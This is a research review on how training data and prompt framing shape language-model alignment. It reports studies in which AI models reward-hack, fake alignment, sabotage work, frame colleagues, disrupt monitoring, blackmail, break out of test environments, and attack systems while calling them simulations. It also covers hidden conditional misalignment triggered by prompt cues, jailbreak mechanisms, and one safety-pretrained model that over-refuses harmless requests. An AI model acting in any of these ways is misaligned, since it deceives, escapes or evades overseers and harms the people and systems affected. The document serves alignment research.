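OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the company reused filters built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. OpenAI then fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even this version did not reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological, chemical and cyber risk.

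A filtered model that does poorly on dangerous tasks might have done poorly without filtering. EleutherAI complains that no company has published a precise measure of how much filtering changed its model's abilities. Casper and colleagues list gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for Deep Ignorance, told Fortune in August 2025 that the big companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly because of competition and copyright. Moonshot's figures for Kimi with and without filtering are a rare exception, but they cover only the later stages of training.

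Experiments on smaller models give mixed evidence about how well filtering will work as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested a filter that removes individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering worked better in the larger models, but they needed proportionally fewer examples to relearn what they had missed. Shilov and colleagues worry that a large model could learn something dangerous from the few documents a filter overlooks. Kimi K3 is about 400 times larger than the largest model of known size in any of these filtering experiments, which O'Brien and colleagues used.

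## Whether reading about bad behavior makes a model behave badly

Filters that remove knowledge of biology or hacking leave in place many stories and essays in which an AI deceives people or resists being switched off. This text explains little about how to do harm, but it might affect a model's disposition. In March 2025, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, writing as TurnTrout (2025), suggested in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that a model trained to predict essays about AIs with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals itself. This idea is called self-fulfilling misalignment.

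Some readers objected that a capable model would work out deception for itself, whatever its developers removed from its training data. Turner replied that a model can know about deception without deceiving anyone. He was concerned that text describing AIs as deceptive might make the model deceive, an idea he calls "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. He wanted developers to change what they train on, but did not want people to stop writing about the risks.

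AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's alignment (how far it acts as its developers intend) and that post-training matters much more. It cites Claude 4 as evidence, although Kutasov and colleagues blame Claude 4's blackmail in fictional tests on expectations about AI from pretraining. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues think those expectations took over only where safety training had left a gap.

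### Four models that read different things about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of Turner's idea. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion in midtraining. One was trained on unfiltered text, starting from the pretrained model that O'Brien and colleagues had used as their unfiltered baseline.

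The researchers trained another model on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI. Their filter excluded any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000" or "OpenAI", or a word like "robot" together with a negative word like "kills". It removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents. The filter was deliberately crude, and it also removed a podcast transcript in which the host advertises a course on networking.

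The remaining two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AIs in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of their training data. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Other language models generated nearly 15 million of these documents as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots.

The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The prompt told the model that it was an AI and asked it to pick an action. The researchers had generated synthetic documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios, which came from articles about AI safety. They held out the other 1,503, which came from a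 textbook, and generated no documents for them.

Tice and colleagues also trained versions with synthetic documents added only late in training, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, before and after post-training.

| Training data about AI | Article questions, base model | Held-out questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training | Held-out questions, after post-training |
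|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Bad examples at the very end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Good examples at the very end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

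The base models' results support Turner's hypothesis, but the gap between 45% and 31% is weak evidence that ordinary writing about AI had given the unfiltered model a tendency to behave badly. A model would score 50% by guessing or by always picking the first option, because every question appeared with its options in both orders. The unfiltered model's 45% may therefore mainly reflect an inability to predict what an AI would do. That model also had the strongest tendency to favor one option position, which would push its score toward 50%.

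The scores far from 50% are more convincing. A model given bad examples at the end of training made misaligned choices 74% of the time. It did so 68% of the time on questions with no matching documents, so it had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. Spreading bad examples throughout training had much less effect, and none on the questions with no matching documents.

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model was trained on almost nothing about AIs in high-stakes situations. The good documents often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so they mention bad behavior along with a reason to avoid it. Adding filtering to the good examples lowered the rate on the article questions from 9% to 4%, a small gain for removing nearly a tenth of the data.

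The good documents also closely resembled the test, which may explain much of their effect. Tice and colleagues tried classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion, but these worked far less well than the documents about dilemmas. The dilemma documents had only small effects on broad personality traits such as agreeableness. They reduced signs of psychopathy and manipulativeness in the base models, but post-training removed most of the differences.

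### What survives post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same post-training, based on the recipe for Olmo 3. It used about 2.15 million sample conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, and both sets included safety examples. The differences between models shrank, but the model with good examples throughout still made misaligned choices less often than the unfiltered one (13% against 35%).

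The model that had read bad examples throughout also ended up better than the unfiltered model, at 27% on the article questions and 19% on the held-out ones. The gap widened to 21% against 34% when the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior makes that behavior easier to target in post-training. But models that had read the bad examples only in midtraining or afterward remained worse than the unfiltered model after post-training.

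This reversal is a tentative result. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the researchers could afford only one run of each, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. The model with bad examples throughout also began to improve early in midtraining, while still training on bad examples at the same rate. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for that.

The model with good examples throughout became slightly worse in post-training, going from 9% to 13%. The researchers say this happened because the safety examples in post-training dealt with toxic or dangerous requests, while the test dealt with deception and power-seeking by AIs. Post-training on one kind of restraint evidently doesn't strengthen every other kind.

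Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the finished models on about 730 million tokens of harmless programming and multiple-choice questions. Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity predicts that the models would drift back toward the behavior they had just after pretraining, but their behavior mostly didn't change. Although Cao and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, it did not weaken the models' choices on this test in the same way. One possible reason is that the test measures what the model says an AI would do in a dilemma, not whether it refuses a user's request.

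The many documents about good machines did not prevent emergent misalignment. They should have given some protection if a fine-tuned model's malice came mainly from stories about evil machines. Their failure is easier to understand if the malice comes from human characters, which Wang and colleagues found in many of the passages that activate the toxic persona latent.

### The same documents in a more capable model

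A model with 6.9 billion parameters can answer multiple-choice questions, but it can't do much as an agent. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a more capable model, similar in size to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. Tomek Korbak and his colleagues made three versions. After pretraining, they trained one on 230,000 of the good documents (about 340 million tokens), one on the same number of bad documents, and one on neither.

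The researchers then trained all three versions to reason, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question-answering. They left out safety training because it could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents.

On Tice and colleagues' questions, the model trained on documents about good behavior did best and the one trained on documents about bad behavior did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the held-out questions. All three models chose the aligned action much more often than Tice and colleagues' models had.

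OpenAI then ran seven conversational tests, including one based on real ChatGPT traffic that tends to elicit deception. In five of them, the model that had read good documents and the model that had read bad ones scored about the same. The first behaved better in a blackmail scenario, while the second did better on questions that require sustained concern for people's well-being. Both did at least as well as a model that had read neither set.

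The agent tests measured whether models would secretly break rules or cheat on programming tasks they could not complete honestly. The three versions had similar average scores. The model trained on good documents was the least likely to collude with other agents or falsify logs, but it was the worst at honestly checking a long document. Further reinforcement learning changed behavior on the conversation and agent tests more than either set of documents did.

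### How far the two studies conflict

The studies' results agree where they overlap. Reading about well-behaved AIs made both kinds of model choose better on questions about AI dilemmas, and reading about badly behaved ones before post-training could make them choose worse. Tice and colleagues didn't test realistic conversations or agents, so OpenAI's results in those settings don't contradict theirs. But OpenAI's results do suggest that better choices on a questionnaire may not carry over to real work.

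Scale might explain why OpenAI saw smaller effects. OpenAI used somewhat less synthetic text than Tice and colleagues put into midtraining, and it was probably a much smaller share of the larger model's training data. OpenAI says that 340 million tokens may have been too few. The timing of the documents in training probably doesn't explain the difference, since late documents had the largest effects on Tice and colleagues' base models.

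The post-training also differed. Tice and colleagues trained their models on sample conversations and preferences, including safety examples, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning without safety examples. Nobody has run both kinds of post-training on the same model after the same documents, so the effect of scale can't be separated from that of post-training.

In both studies, reading about bad AIs sometimes led to better behavior later. OpenAI suggests that documents about misbehavior, whether the AI in them gives in to temptation or resists it, make the subject more prominent in the model and help it learn good behavior faster. It also raises the less welcome possibility that a model that has read these documents is simply better at noticing when it is being tested, because they describe AIs under observation.

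Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had more success with documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs. In the best case, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. Some stories showed the AI setting boundaries or staying calm in ordinary but difficult conversations, and narrated its reasons and feelings. Blackmail was also the only conversation test on which OpenAI's good documents clearly beat its bad ones, so the two companies' results differ less than their conclusions.

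The type of document may explain some of the remaining difference. Anthropic's documents describe one character's values in detail and explain its reasons, while OpenAI's describe many AIs that each choose between two actions. The reinforcement learning also differed, since only Anthropic's rewarded harmlessness.

### How easily a few examples override the documents

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values because they had first been trained on documents about different sets of principles. This suggests that documents can determine how a model interprets examples that fit more than one motive.

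*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* tests how robust this effect is with an invented game in which an AI assigns trading crews to voyages. Some models first read 190 million tokens about AIs that follow a charter for sharing work fairly, and others read about AIs that maximize profit. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 decisions that fit both motives. When the motives later conflicted, a model of up to 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90% of the time after reading about the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time after reading about profit.

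The researchers next replaced 164 of the 8,192 decisions, or 2%, with ones that favored profit over the charter. The model that had read about the charter now followed it only 13% of the time. A similar change in the opposite direction cut the profit-favoring model's rate of choosing profit from 92% to 46%. In ordinary conversation, the model that had mostly stopped following the charter could still describe it, and still expressed a preference for rules over profit about as often as before.

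The model kept its knowledge of the charter but lost most of its disposition to follow it. If this result holds outside one simple game, reading gives a model a default that a few demonstrations can replace. That would support AI Futures Project's claim that post-training matters more. It would also mean that stories about bad AIs are less dangerous than Turner feared, if post-training covers the situations the model will work in.

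In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples illustrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Reading about all seven raised the largest model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, but it still broke them about half the time. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced documents showing AIs applying those two rules with general descriptions, so the models evidently learned more from the examples.

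### Toxic text and the dilemma it seemed to create

Stories about AI are a special case, because the tests tell the model that it is an AI. Much more of the harmful text on the internet is by and about people. For years, developers filtered out insults and slurs. In an early study of the effects, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. Filtering out toxic documents made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at answering questions in general.

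Toxic text can be high-quality text. Longpre and colleagues found that books were the most toxic of their sources, according to an automatic classifier, and also among the most useful for training. Documents with high toxicity scores were better written on average than those with low scores. Removing low-quality text made models more capable but also more toxic, so developers seemed to face a tradeoff between increasing capability and reducing toxicity.

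That choice assumes that toxicity after pretraining is what matters, but hardly anyone uses a base model directly. Lee and colleagues found that preference training bypasses a model's toxic components without erasing them. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests that if later training can't remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, giving the model a clearer idea of toxicity during pretraining might help the later training find and suppress it.

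### Why more toxic text could make toxicity easier to control

A language model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts can't all be at right angles to each other. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement, and they measure it for each concept as the highest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other concept's.

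If the directions for toxicity and medical language have a cosine similarity of 0.8, subtracting 10 units of toxicity also removes 8 units of medical language, so making the model less toxic also makes it worse at medicine. If the similarity were 0.2, the same change would remove only 2 units of medical language.

To see how training data affects entanglement, Li and colleagues built a tiny model with four-dimensional activations. They trained it on sequences from three random processes, each of which produced four features, for a total of 12. Among any 12 directions in four dimensions, at least one pair has a similarity of √((12 − 4) ÷ (11 × 4)), or about 0.43, or more, so some entanglement was inevitable. When one process supplied very little data, its features were more entangled than the others. As the researchers added data from that process, their entanglement fell toward the average.

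The toy model suggests that a language model trained on carefully cleaned text might represent toxicity poorly, in a direction shared with more common concepts. Li and colleagues tested this by training several 1-billion-parameter versions of Olmo. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and varied the share of training data that came from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, from 0% to 25%.

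Models trained on more 4chan data were better at recognizing toxic text. Probes also found toxicity a little more easily in the activations of the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in those of the clean model. Of the 50 tokens closest to the probe's direction, about 11 were toxic for the 4chan model and six for the clean one. These differences are modest, but in the direction the toy model predicted.

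### A more toxic model that becomes less toxic

The next table compares the clean model with one trained on 10% 4chan text. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of prompts that tend to draw out abuse. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more toxic answers. The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher loss means more damage to its general ability.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
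|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
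| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model on both tests, but every treatment reversed the order. Direct preference optimization lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score by only 2.5 points and the 4chan model's by 22. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model ended up less than half as toxic as the clean model, with almost the same general ability.

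The steering results are harder to compare, because the same strength of steering raised the 4chan model's loss more. With medium steering, the 4chan model's loss rose to 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. At these similar losses, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The preference training results therefore support Li and colleagues' conclusion more strongly than the steering results do.

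Adding 4chan text reduced toxicity only up to a point. After preference training, the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts was 13.0 with 10% 4chan text and 16.0 with 20%, both far below the clean model's 29.7. Li and colleagues recommend finding the best amount by experiment and say that 25% is far too much.

The researchers also attacked the models with computer-generated strings designed to get harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 4chan model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%, though with only 200 prompts, the 4chan model's advantage could be chance. Any benefit from training on abusive posts appeared only when steering suppressed the toxicity.

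These models were small and trained on far less text than a commercial model. A toxicity score measures wording, so a polite answer with dangerous advice could score close to zero. The experiment is good evidence that exposure can make one kind of bad output easier to suppress, but it can't show whether training on text about fraud would do the same for fraud.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of removing it

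The 4chan posts came with no commentary. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harm, then had a language model rewrite the harmful pages, keeping the subject matter but adding context and explaining the risks. One original page was an image gallery that included a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that racism led people to do terrible things.

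The rewritten collection contains 100 billion tokens. The researchers also turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which someone politely refuses a harmful request and explains why, and short articles about the moral lesson. In many of the dialogues, they replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations, such as student and teacher. They inserted a special tag near harmful passages that remained in the data. When the finished model wrote an answer, a search method could steer it away from text likely to lead to that tag.

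Maini and colleagues report that attacks on their 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded 8.4% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a model with ordinary pretraining. Their model scored no worse on standard tests but was somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests. Because they combined filtering, rewriting, refusals and tags, the improvement doesn't measure the effect of rewriting alone. Filtering alone seems unlikely to explain it, since filtering sometimes made their models easier to jailbreak.

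### What exposure means for learning and restraint

Base models generally behave worse when trained on more bad text. They became more toxic with more 4chan data and chose worse actions after reading about bad AIs late in training. After post-training, however, the model trained on 4chan data was the less toxic one. This would not happen if models simply copied the behavior in their training data, so anyone who holds the learned-content view needs to explain how a model can learn more about a bad behavior and show less of it.

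Sutherland's theory can explain part of this, because in it, disapproval of crime matters as well as approval. Maini and colleagues rewrote pages that treated cruelty as normal so that they condemned it. Tice and colleagues' good examples also worked better than a filter, which removed criticism of bad AIs along with everything else about them. But the theory doesn't explain why adding 4chan posts should help, since they contain a lot of approval of cruelty and presumably little criticism of it.

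A simpler explanation, on the restraint view, is that a model can suppress toxicity more precisely if it can tell toxicity apart from other things. Gottfredson and Hirschi thought that parents must notice bad behavior before they can correct it, and a clear representation of toxicity may similarly give preference training something specific to correct. Chua and colleagues found that models resist jailbreaks better when recognition of harm is linked to refusal, which also suggests that recognition helps restraint.

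This explanation is a problem for the restraint view, because self-control theory suggested that filtering would remove knowledge without affecting restraint. If a model needs to have read about bad behavior to restrain it well, then restraint depends on learned content, and filtering can accidentally weaken it. This is less of a problem for the learned-character view, since a considerate person usually knows what cruelty looks like.

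The timing of exposure is a problem for any close comparison with people. Sutherland thought influences early in life count more than later ones, but in Tice and colleagues' experiment, a model given 500 million tokens about bad AIs at the end of training made misaligned choices 46% of the time after post-training. A model given eleven times as much of this text, spread over the whole of training, made them only 27% of the time.

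## Whether the meaning given to a bad act changes what a model learns from it

In Sutherland's theory, people learn how to do an act and also whether others regard it as acceptable. An apprentice who watches a locksmith open a front door learns the same technique whether or not the owner asked for help, but learns something different about what locksmiths consider acceptable. Betley and colleagues ran a control in which users requested insecure code for teaching, and the results suggested that something similar happens in language models. Researchers have since tested the idea on models that cheat, and some have turned it into a training method.

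### Misconduct that spreads from learned cheating

In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. On a coding task, for example, it may make the program exit with a success code before any tests run.

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat like this. They told a model about several cheats, either in its instructions or through synthetic documents in its training data, then trained it on coding tasks where the cheats worked. Once it had learned to cheat, the model also misbehaved in unrelated tests. It pretended to share its developers' goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage work. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), who repeated the procedure with public models, describe it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment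 from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that ordinary safety training removed only some of the misconduct. Reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts eliminated it in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent. A model that had sabotaged 10 out of 100 agent tasks before the training might still have sabotaged seven afterward. Kutasov and colleagues attributed Claude Sonnet 4's blackmail to a similar gap in safety training.

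Golechha and colleagues got less consistent results from Olmo 3 and gpt-oss models. Both Olmo models learned to cheat after training on synthetic documents about cheating, and their average misconduct rate across six tests was between 5.7% and 12.8%. Most of this came from one test, in which they framed a colleague 15% to 65% of the time. On Betley and colleagues' open-ended questions, the rate was 2.1% to 3.5%. Training on the documents also increased misconduct in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen. Some of the misconduct may therefore come from training on documents about cheating rather than from cheating itself.

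Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more recent experiment with a much more capable model, a version of Claude Opus that the company deliberately trained on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organizations' systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Anthropic later reported that the model attacked a simulated version of the AI company Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

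These attacks were a means to a high score, unlike the cruelty of the models trained on insecure code. Cheating may teach a model to be an agent that does whatever a task rewards, rather than to be a villain. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their models that learned to cheat became more deceptive but not broadly malicious.

### Asking for the bad act in advance

If a model draws conclusions about itself from a bad act, developers might change those conclusions by changing the request. In inoculation prompting, they add a sentence requesting or permitting the bad behavior to the training prompts. They train the model on the unchanged answers, then leave the sentence out when people use the model. Two teams introduced the method in October 2025.

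Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested the method in *Inoculation Prompting* on harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added prompt, the model picked up both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals.

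Tan and colleagues then used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models on insecure code, on cheating, and on unpopular tastes, such as out-of-tune recorder solos. All three datasets, even the one about tastes, caused some emergent misalignment when models were trained without the prompt, and adding it during training almost eliminated the misalignment. The models trained with the prompt still learned the narrow behavior in the data, such as writing insecure code, and showed it when the prompt was removed. Tan and colleagues suggest that this behavior remained because the prompt described malice and not the code.

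In the other paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used training prompts that asked for the bad act itself, and models learned less of it. One of their datasets consisted entirely of programs that cheat. For example, a function that should find a number's smallest prime divisor always returns 2, which passes the given test because the test uses the number 10. The researchers added an instruction to the prompts asking for code that would work only on the given test. With two of the four instructions they tried, a small Qwen model wrote correct programs more often after this training than before it. The method also reduced abusive replies to Reddit posts, reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and agreement with users' wrong answers to math problems.

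*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, a later study, questions the last of these results. It uses a rebuilt version of the math task that makes shortcuts harder, and finds that models rarely learn to correct the user. The prompt can discourage a model from learning to endorse wrong answers, but it doesn't teach the model to give the right ones.

Other replications are also mixed. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three 6.9-billion-parameter models, two of which had been trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. Inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3% in all three. A sentence in the fine-tuning prompts therefore reduced emergent misalignment, which Tice and colleagues' large collection of similar documents had not done. But when Golechha and colleagues tried several prompts during reinforcement learning, the results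 were unclear, and the model framed colleagues and disrupted monitoring most often with inoculation prompts. They tested only one small model, and their training setting may have limited misalignment in general.

The most important result comes from Anthropic's own training, where Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation reduced the misconduct that followed from cheating by 75% to 90%. They also report that Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude. The company has also tried to remove the opportunities to cheat. In April 2026, it paused changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, including cheating and broken tasks.

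### Why the request changes the lesson

Tan and colleagues think that inoculation works by making the bad answer less surprising. Training changes a model more when the model gave the next words in the training data a low probability. Suppose a model gives a malicious answer a probability of 1% without the added prompt and 60% with it. The loss on that answer, which is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, then falls from 4.6 to 0.5, and training pushes the model much less toward being malicious in general.

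The persona selection model leads to a similar conclusion. In the earlier example, one dangerous answer raised the probability that the Assistant was a saboteur from 1% to about 34%. Suppose instead that the user had asked for a dangerous answer to use in a safety quiz, and that a conscientious adviser and a saboteur would each supply it half the time. The answer would then not be evidence for either persona, and the probability of a saboteur would stay at (0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5), or 1%.

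Several experiments suggest that the meaning of the prompt matters. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo prompt that closely resembled a working one but did not mention the errors in the code, and it gave no protection. They also taught a small Qwen model that "You are Bob" goes with answers in Spanish. That phrase could then inoculate the model against learning to answer in Spanish, although it doesn't mention a language. A matching phrase for capital letters, "You are Alice", worked less well. Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that best elicited a bad behavior before training usually gave the best protection against learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so none of the prompts elicited cheating.

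These results rule out the simplest learned-content account, in which a model always learns the same thing from the same bad answers. Sutherland's version fits the results better because it includes attitudes as well as techniques in what a model can learn.

The restraint view offers little explanation of why framing matters. A defender could argue that a bad act trains a model to override its restraint only when the act is unrequested. That might explain the results for insecure code, but it can't easily explain the results for unpopular tastes. Models have no restraint against recommending recorder solos, yet training on such answers caused some misalignment, and the inoculation prompt reduced it.

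### When the framing comes back

The added prompt might also teach a model to misbehave only when it sees that prompt, so the model would appear safe in tests that leave it out. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and they found it even in the classroom version of the insecure-code experiment. GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. GPT-4o showed hardly any of this effect.

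Another of their experiments trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the training data's answer format, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues then added the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler without the prompt but did so nearly every time with it. Many also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", though the rates varied widely between training runs.

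If training had taught the model that it was permitted to play a part, telling it not to should stop the behavior. The words of the prompt seem to have become a cue that works partly independently of their meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem when researchers use an invented word to mark bad behavior in midtraining, where even prompts that negated the marking often brought the behavior back. Similar activations may explain some of this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that revived the most bad behavior produced activations closer to those from the training prompt, and that this similarity predicted the behavior's return better than the wording did.

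Good training data can hide misconduct in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when they asked it to format its answers as Python code. The small sets of good examples that Wang and colleagues used to repair their models may also have left some misalignment that ordinary questions don't reveal.

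Conditional misalignment is a problem for the idea that a model has one consistent character. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. A few words in an otherwise harmless instruction can trigger the misaligned behavior. People also behave differently at work and among friends, but rarely because of such a small cue.

Anthropic's method may leave less misalignment behind than these experiments suggest. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, so the prompt has already made the bad answers likely. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When they restored the training prompt, 11.6% of its answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Harmless and opposite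 prompts no longer had any effect. Training a DeepSeek model on written reasoning as well as answers reduced its rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, though part of that improvement seems to have come from the format alone. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning itself.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible fix, which is to restore the inoculation prompt and train the model to answer as it would without that prompt. This requires knowing which prompt to restore, but developers may not know all the cues that a large, mixed dataset has created.

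### Learning to act on permission

A model that learns "this is acceptable when someone asks for it" may become too willing to do what people ask. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to follow instructions requesting the bad behavior. One of them, a version of Qwen 2.5, also complied more with harmful requests in general. Inoculation could therefore reduce unprompted bad behavior while making a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding training examples in which the model refuses harmful instructions.

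A model can also treat a bad act as permitted because of what it concludes about its situation. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation despite strong evidence that it was real. When Anthropic recreated the situation in an actual simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, and in all of those runs it had described at least part of the setting as fake. Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training, so any link to inoculation is speculative. But an instruction that makes a bad act acceptable in training is safe only if the model can tell when the instruction no longer applies.

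## What successful jailbreaks show about knowledge and restraint

Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while describing them as a simulation. In a jailbreak, a user deliberately tries to cause this kind of failure.

When a jailbreak works, at least three things could have gone wrong. The model may not have recognized the request as harmful, for example because the user disguised it. It may have recognized the harm but failed to refuse, for example because the user kept pressing. Or it may have taken on a character who wouldn't refuse.

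The restraint view predicts that a jailbroken model will recognize a harmful request but fail to refuse it. If the jailbreak changes the model's character instead, that would support the learned-character view. If the model doesn't recognize the harm, that best fits the learned-content view, because its answer then depends on what it has learned about which requests are acceptable. Failing to recognize harm is weak evidence for the restraint view, since the model's restraint may be strong but never have been triggered.

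### Competing goals and gaps in safety training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations of why jailbreaks work, and later researchers have built on them. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, and they penalize it for refusing harmless requests. A jailbreak can make these goals conflict, so that refusing the harmful request would also mean disobeying an instruction that looks innocent.

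The other explanation is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that its safety training did not cover. If a model can read 50 languages but its developers wrote sample refusals in only five, it might refuse a question in English but answer the same question in one of the other 45.

Competing objectives suggest that the model recognizes the harm and helps anyway, while mismatched generalization could also mean that it doesn't recognize the harm. Wei and colleagues reasoned from models' training and behavior, which can't show what a model recognized. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for particular failures as poorly understood.

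### Whether different jailbreaks do the same thing inside a model

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) looked for a common mechanism behind 26 types of jailbreak, using 352 harmful requests and seven chat models. For each type that worked well, they compared a model's activations at the end of a request with and without the jailbreak. The average difference gave a direction for that type. In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, these directions had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66, so quite different jailbreaks changed the models' activity in similar ways.

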